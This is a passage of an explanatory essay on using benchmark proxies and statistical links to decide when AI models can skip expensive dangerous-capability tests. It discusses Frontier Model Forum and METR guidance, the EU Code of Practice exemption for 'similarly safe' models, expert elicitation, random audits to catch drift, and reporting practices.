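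The Forum's guidance allows a developer to accept a new model that scores slightly higher than the reference without a deeper assessment, if both are far from a threshold of concern. Over several models, these small increases can add up. Suppose the made-up system at 0.50 passed an expensive test, and the developer then accepted five successors without running the test again, each 0.2 more capable than the last. The fifth would have a capability of 1.50, and with a ρ of 0.9 its risk would be 11 percent. The developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that took the expensive test. Some developers also do a fuller assessment after a set total increase in performance or a set period of time.

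METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. Under it, a developer treats a model as safe from catastrophic misuse if the model scores below a set level on every general benchmark, scores below another level on every benchmark of dangerous capabilities, and has no special training on chemical or biological data. The template leaves the levels blank but gives reference scores. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79 percent and GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent. If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer moves to more thorough evaluations, such as having non-experts attempt safe tasks with and without the model.

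METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and sets the levels low to compensate. Requiring a model to score below every level also guards against models that are strong in only one area. In the earlier example with a separate biology capability, the new system scored 1.5 on the biology benchmark and at most 0.5 on the others. A developer that set the level at 1 on each benchmark would send the system for further tests, whereas the one-factor model barely raised its estimate of the system's risk.

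Setting a separate limit on each benchmark produces more false alarms. With ten benchmarks like C, each with a limit of 1, a system of exactly average capability would exceed at least one limit 57 percent of the time. This may not matter for a developer far behind the frontier, since its models should score well below the limits.

Evaluators can also clear a system because it lacks something an attacker would need. METR suggests using tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous capability and that the model can't do even after serious efforts to help it succeed. If novices can't finish a project without a correct design, and a system never produces one, its help won't be enough, however closely designs and success are correlated among stronger systems. This argument can work without any trials, but it depends on choosing the right prerequisite. The Frontier Model Forum warns that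 a model that fails at one bottleneck may help in ways nobody tested, and that attackers could combine models with different strengths.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets them use cheap tests both to prompt further assessment and to help justify skipping some work. In the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at chosen points in a model's life, and the results can lead to a broader or deeper assessment. Signatories must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, though they need not repeat earlier work that still applies.

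The Code of Practice's rule on outside evaluators resembles a clearing rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), independent experts must assess a model unless it is already proven comparably safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that a model counts as "similarly safe" to one that already complies if it performs comparably on benchmarks and resembles it in other ways, such as architecture. Companies usually have this information only about their own models.

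The exemption could cover many models. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker calls the notion of safer models "pretty broad ranging" and imagines a developer training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Evidence that Opus is safe could then support the case for Sonnet, if Sonnet has similar safeguards.

Whether this is reasonable depends on u, the part of the target that capability doesn't explain. Suppose ρ is 0.5, and two related systems both have a capability known to be exactly 0.50. A perfect trial of the first measures its target at 0.25, as predicted. If the two systems' values of u are unrelated, the trial adds no information about the second, whose risk remains 2.2 percent. If the values correlate at 0.5, the risk falls to just under 1 percent, and at 0.8 it falls to 0.04 percent.

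The exemption therefore assumes that related models share most of what the benchmarks don't measure. This is plausible for two sizes of one model with the same training and tools, but less so if one has had extra training in biology, even if their benchmark scores match. Only trials of several models from the same family could measure how much they share.

### When there are too few pairs

No public set of uplift trials is large enough to estimate ρ well, so an evaluator who wants a probability now has to ask experts. Most people have no intuition about a correlation, but they can estimate success rates. Suppose an expert expects 10 percent of novices to finish a task with an average system, and 14 percent with a system one standard deviation more capable. These rates differ by 0.38 in log odds. If the target has a standard deviation of 0.69 across systems on that scale, as in the earlier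 illustration, the expert's answers imply a ρ of 0.38/0.69 = 0.55.

Experts will give different answers, and the evaluator should include that spread in the calculation. If experts consider ρ values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely, the system at 0.50 has a risk of 1.7 percent, so the evaluator runs the expensive test on it.

Jackson and colleagues propose a more detailed approach for cyber risks, a Bayesian network. The analyst draws a diagram of the factors that lead to harm and gives each one a probability that depends on the factors before it. These probabilities can come from benchmark results, reports of attacks and expert judgement, and the analyst updates them as new evidence arrives. Splitting a vague link into smaller steps makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but if the probabilities are mostly guesses, the result can still look more precise than it is.

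Experts can also misjudge how well people will perform in a laboratory. The virologists in the forecasting study overestimated the success rate of unaided novices more than fourfold. Evaluators should therefore check the experts' predictions against trials the experts haven't seen, and widen their intervals if too many results fall outside them.

Even one good trial can greatly change an elicited link. If the evaluator who considers ρ values of 0.9 and 0.5 equally likely runs a perfect trial of another system with an estimated capability of 0.50 and finds a target of 2.0, that result is about five times as probable under the weak link (ρ = 0.5). The probability of the strong link (ρ = 0.9) therefore falls from 50 to 16 percent. A result of 0.45, exactly what the strong link predicts, would raise that probability only to 63 percent. The made-up system's risk would then be 1.02 percent, still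 just above the limit. A second such result from a third system would lower the risk to 0.8 percent, below the limit. Real trials are noisy, and ρ could take many other values, so in practice it would take more than two trials to bring the risk below the limit.

The remaining options are to run the expensive test or to use the proxies only as an alarm. The test is the better choice for a system near the danger threshold, and its result also helps to estimate the link between proxy scores and the dangerous capability for later systems. With an alarm, a high score triggers the test or extra precautions, but a low score doesn't exempt a system from either. METR suggests publishing two sets of scores for this purpose: early warning levels, below which the developer is confident that a model isn't dangerous, and the scores the developer would expect from a dangerous model. A wide gap between the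 two means the developer knows little about the link.

When the link between proxy scores and the dangerous capability is uncertain, using the proxy estimate to raise an alarm is safer than using it to clear a system, but someone still has to decide what to do with systems that don't trigger the alarm. The Frontier Model Forum considers realistic simulations too expensive to run on every model. It suggests using them periodically to assess the overall risk, then applying the results to representative models. This is a sensible compromise, though applying a result from one model to another again requires a link.

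### How clearing hides drift

The link between the proxy and the expensive test can weaken among cleared systems without anyone noticing, because nobody runs the expensive test on them. Schultzberg simulated this problem with 150 product changes per period. From the seventh period on, among changes that raised the true test score by more than 2 points, those with higher scores helped customers less, as if developers had learned to satisfy the test without improving the product. The rule still released about 19 changes per period, and 31 percent of them were harmful, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the experiments that still took place detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulation runs.

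The remedy is to run the expensive test on a random share of the cases that the rule would otherwise clear. When developers audited 40 percent of these cases, they detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three and a half periods after it began. Harmful releases after the link changed fell from 59 to 23 per run. Adding the audit results to the data and re-estimating the rule was less effective, with 31 harmful releases per run, because no rule based on the proxy alone could meet its guarantee after the change.

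Random selection matters because developers might otherwise choose systems they expect to pass, and worried evaluators might choose systems they expect to fail. Neither sample would represent the cleared systems. Testing cleared systems also helps estimate the slope of the link, because they lie at one end of the tested range and results far from the middle are the most useful for that estimate.

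AI evaluators will run far fewer audits than a software company. If they cleared 20 flagship models a year and audited a tenth of them, they would run two audits a year. Suppose 10 percent of cleared models were dangerous, which is ten times the limit. Two audits would have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous model, and it would take 22 audits, or 11 years, to raise that chance to 90 percent.

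Comparing each result with its prediction is much more efficient than counting dangerous systems. If better tools raised every system's target by one standard deviation, two trials with no measurement error would detect the shift about 83 percent of the time with a ρ of 0.9 and 48 percent of the time with a ρ of 0.5, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. With a trial reliability of 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, the chance would be about 34 percent even with a ρ of 0.9. A few audits can reveal a large change in the link within a year or two, but small changes could go unnoticed for much longer.

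A software company can audit a change while releasing it to most customers, because it can withdraw the change later. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to audit the model before release.

### What to report

Readers can check a clearing decision only if the evaluator publishes the link and the limit along with the scores. For the made-up system, with two equally likely links, the main entries would be:

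| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and danger threshold | z, dangerous above 2 |
| Estimated capability, with 95% interval | 0.50 (−0.19 to 1.20), from benchmarks A, B and C |
| Link and its source | ρ of 0.9 or 0.5, equally likely; expert judgement, no trials |
| Limit | 1%, chosen before testing |
| Estimated risk | 1.3% (0.2% with the strong link, 2.4% with the weak one) |
| Decision | Run the expensive test |
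| What would change the decision | At least 64% confidence in the strong link |

For a real system, the evaluator should also name the version tested, its safeguards and tools, and the systems whose trials were used to estimate the link. If the new system is more capable than all of them, the report should say that the estimate is an extrapolation. It should also show how much the estimated risk depends on convenient assumptions. Here, using the heavier-tailed distribution from the earlier example would raise the risk from 1.3 to 1.6 percent.

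An evaluator who clears a system should state the audit rate and publish the results of past audits, including those that contradicted the prediction. The clearance should also have an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people often find better ways to use a model within months of its release, so a system safe to clear in January may need a trial by summer.
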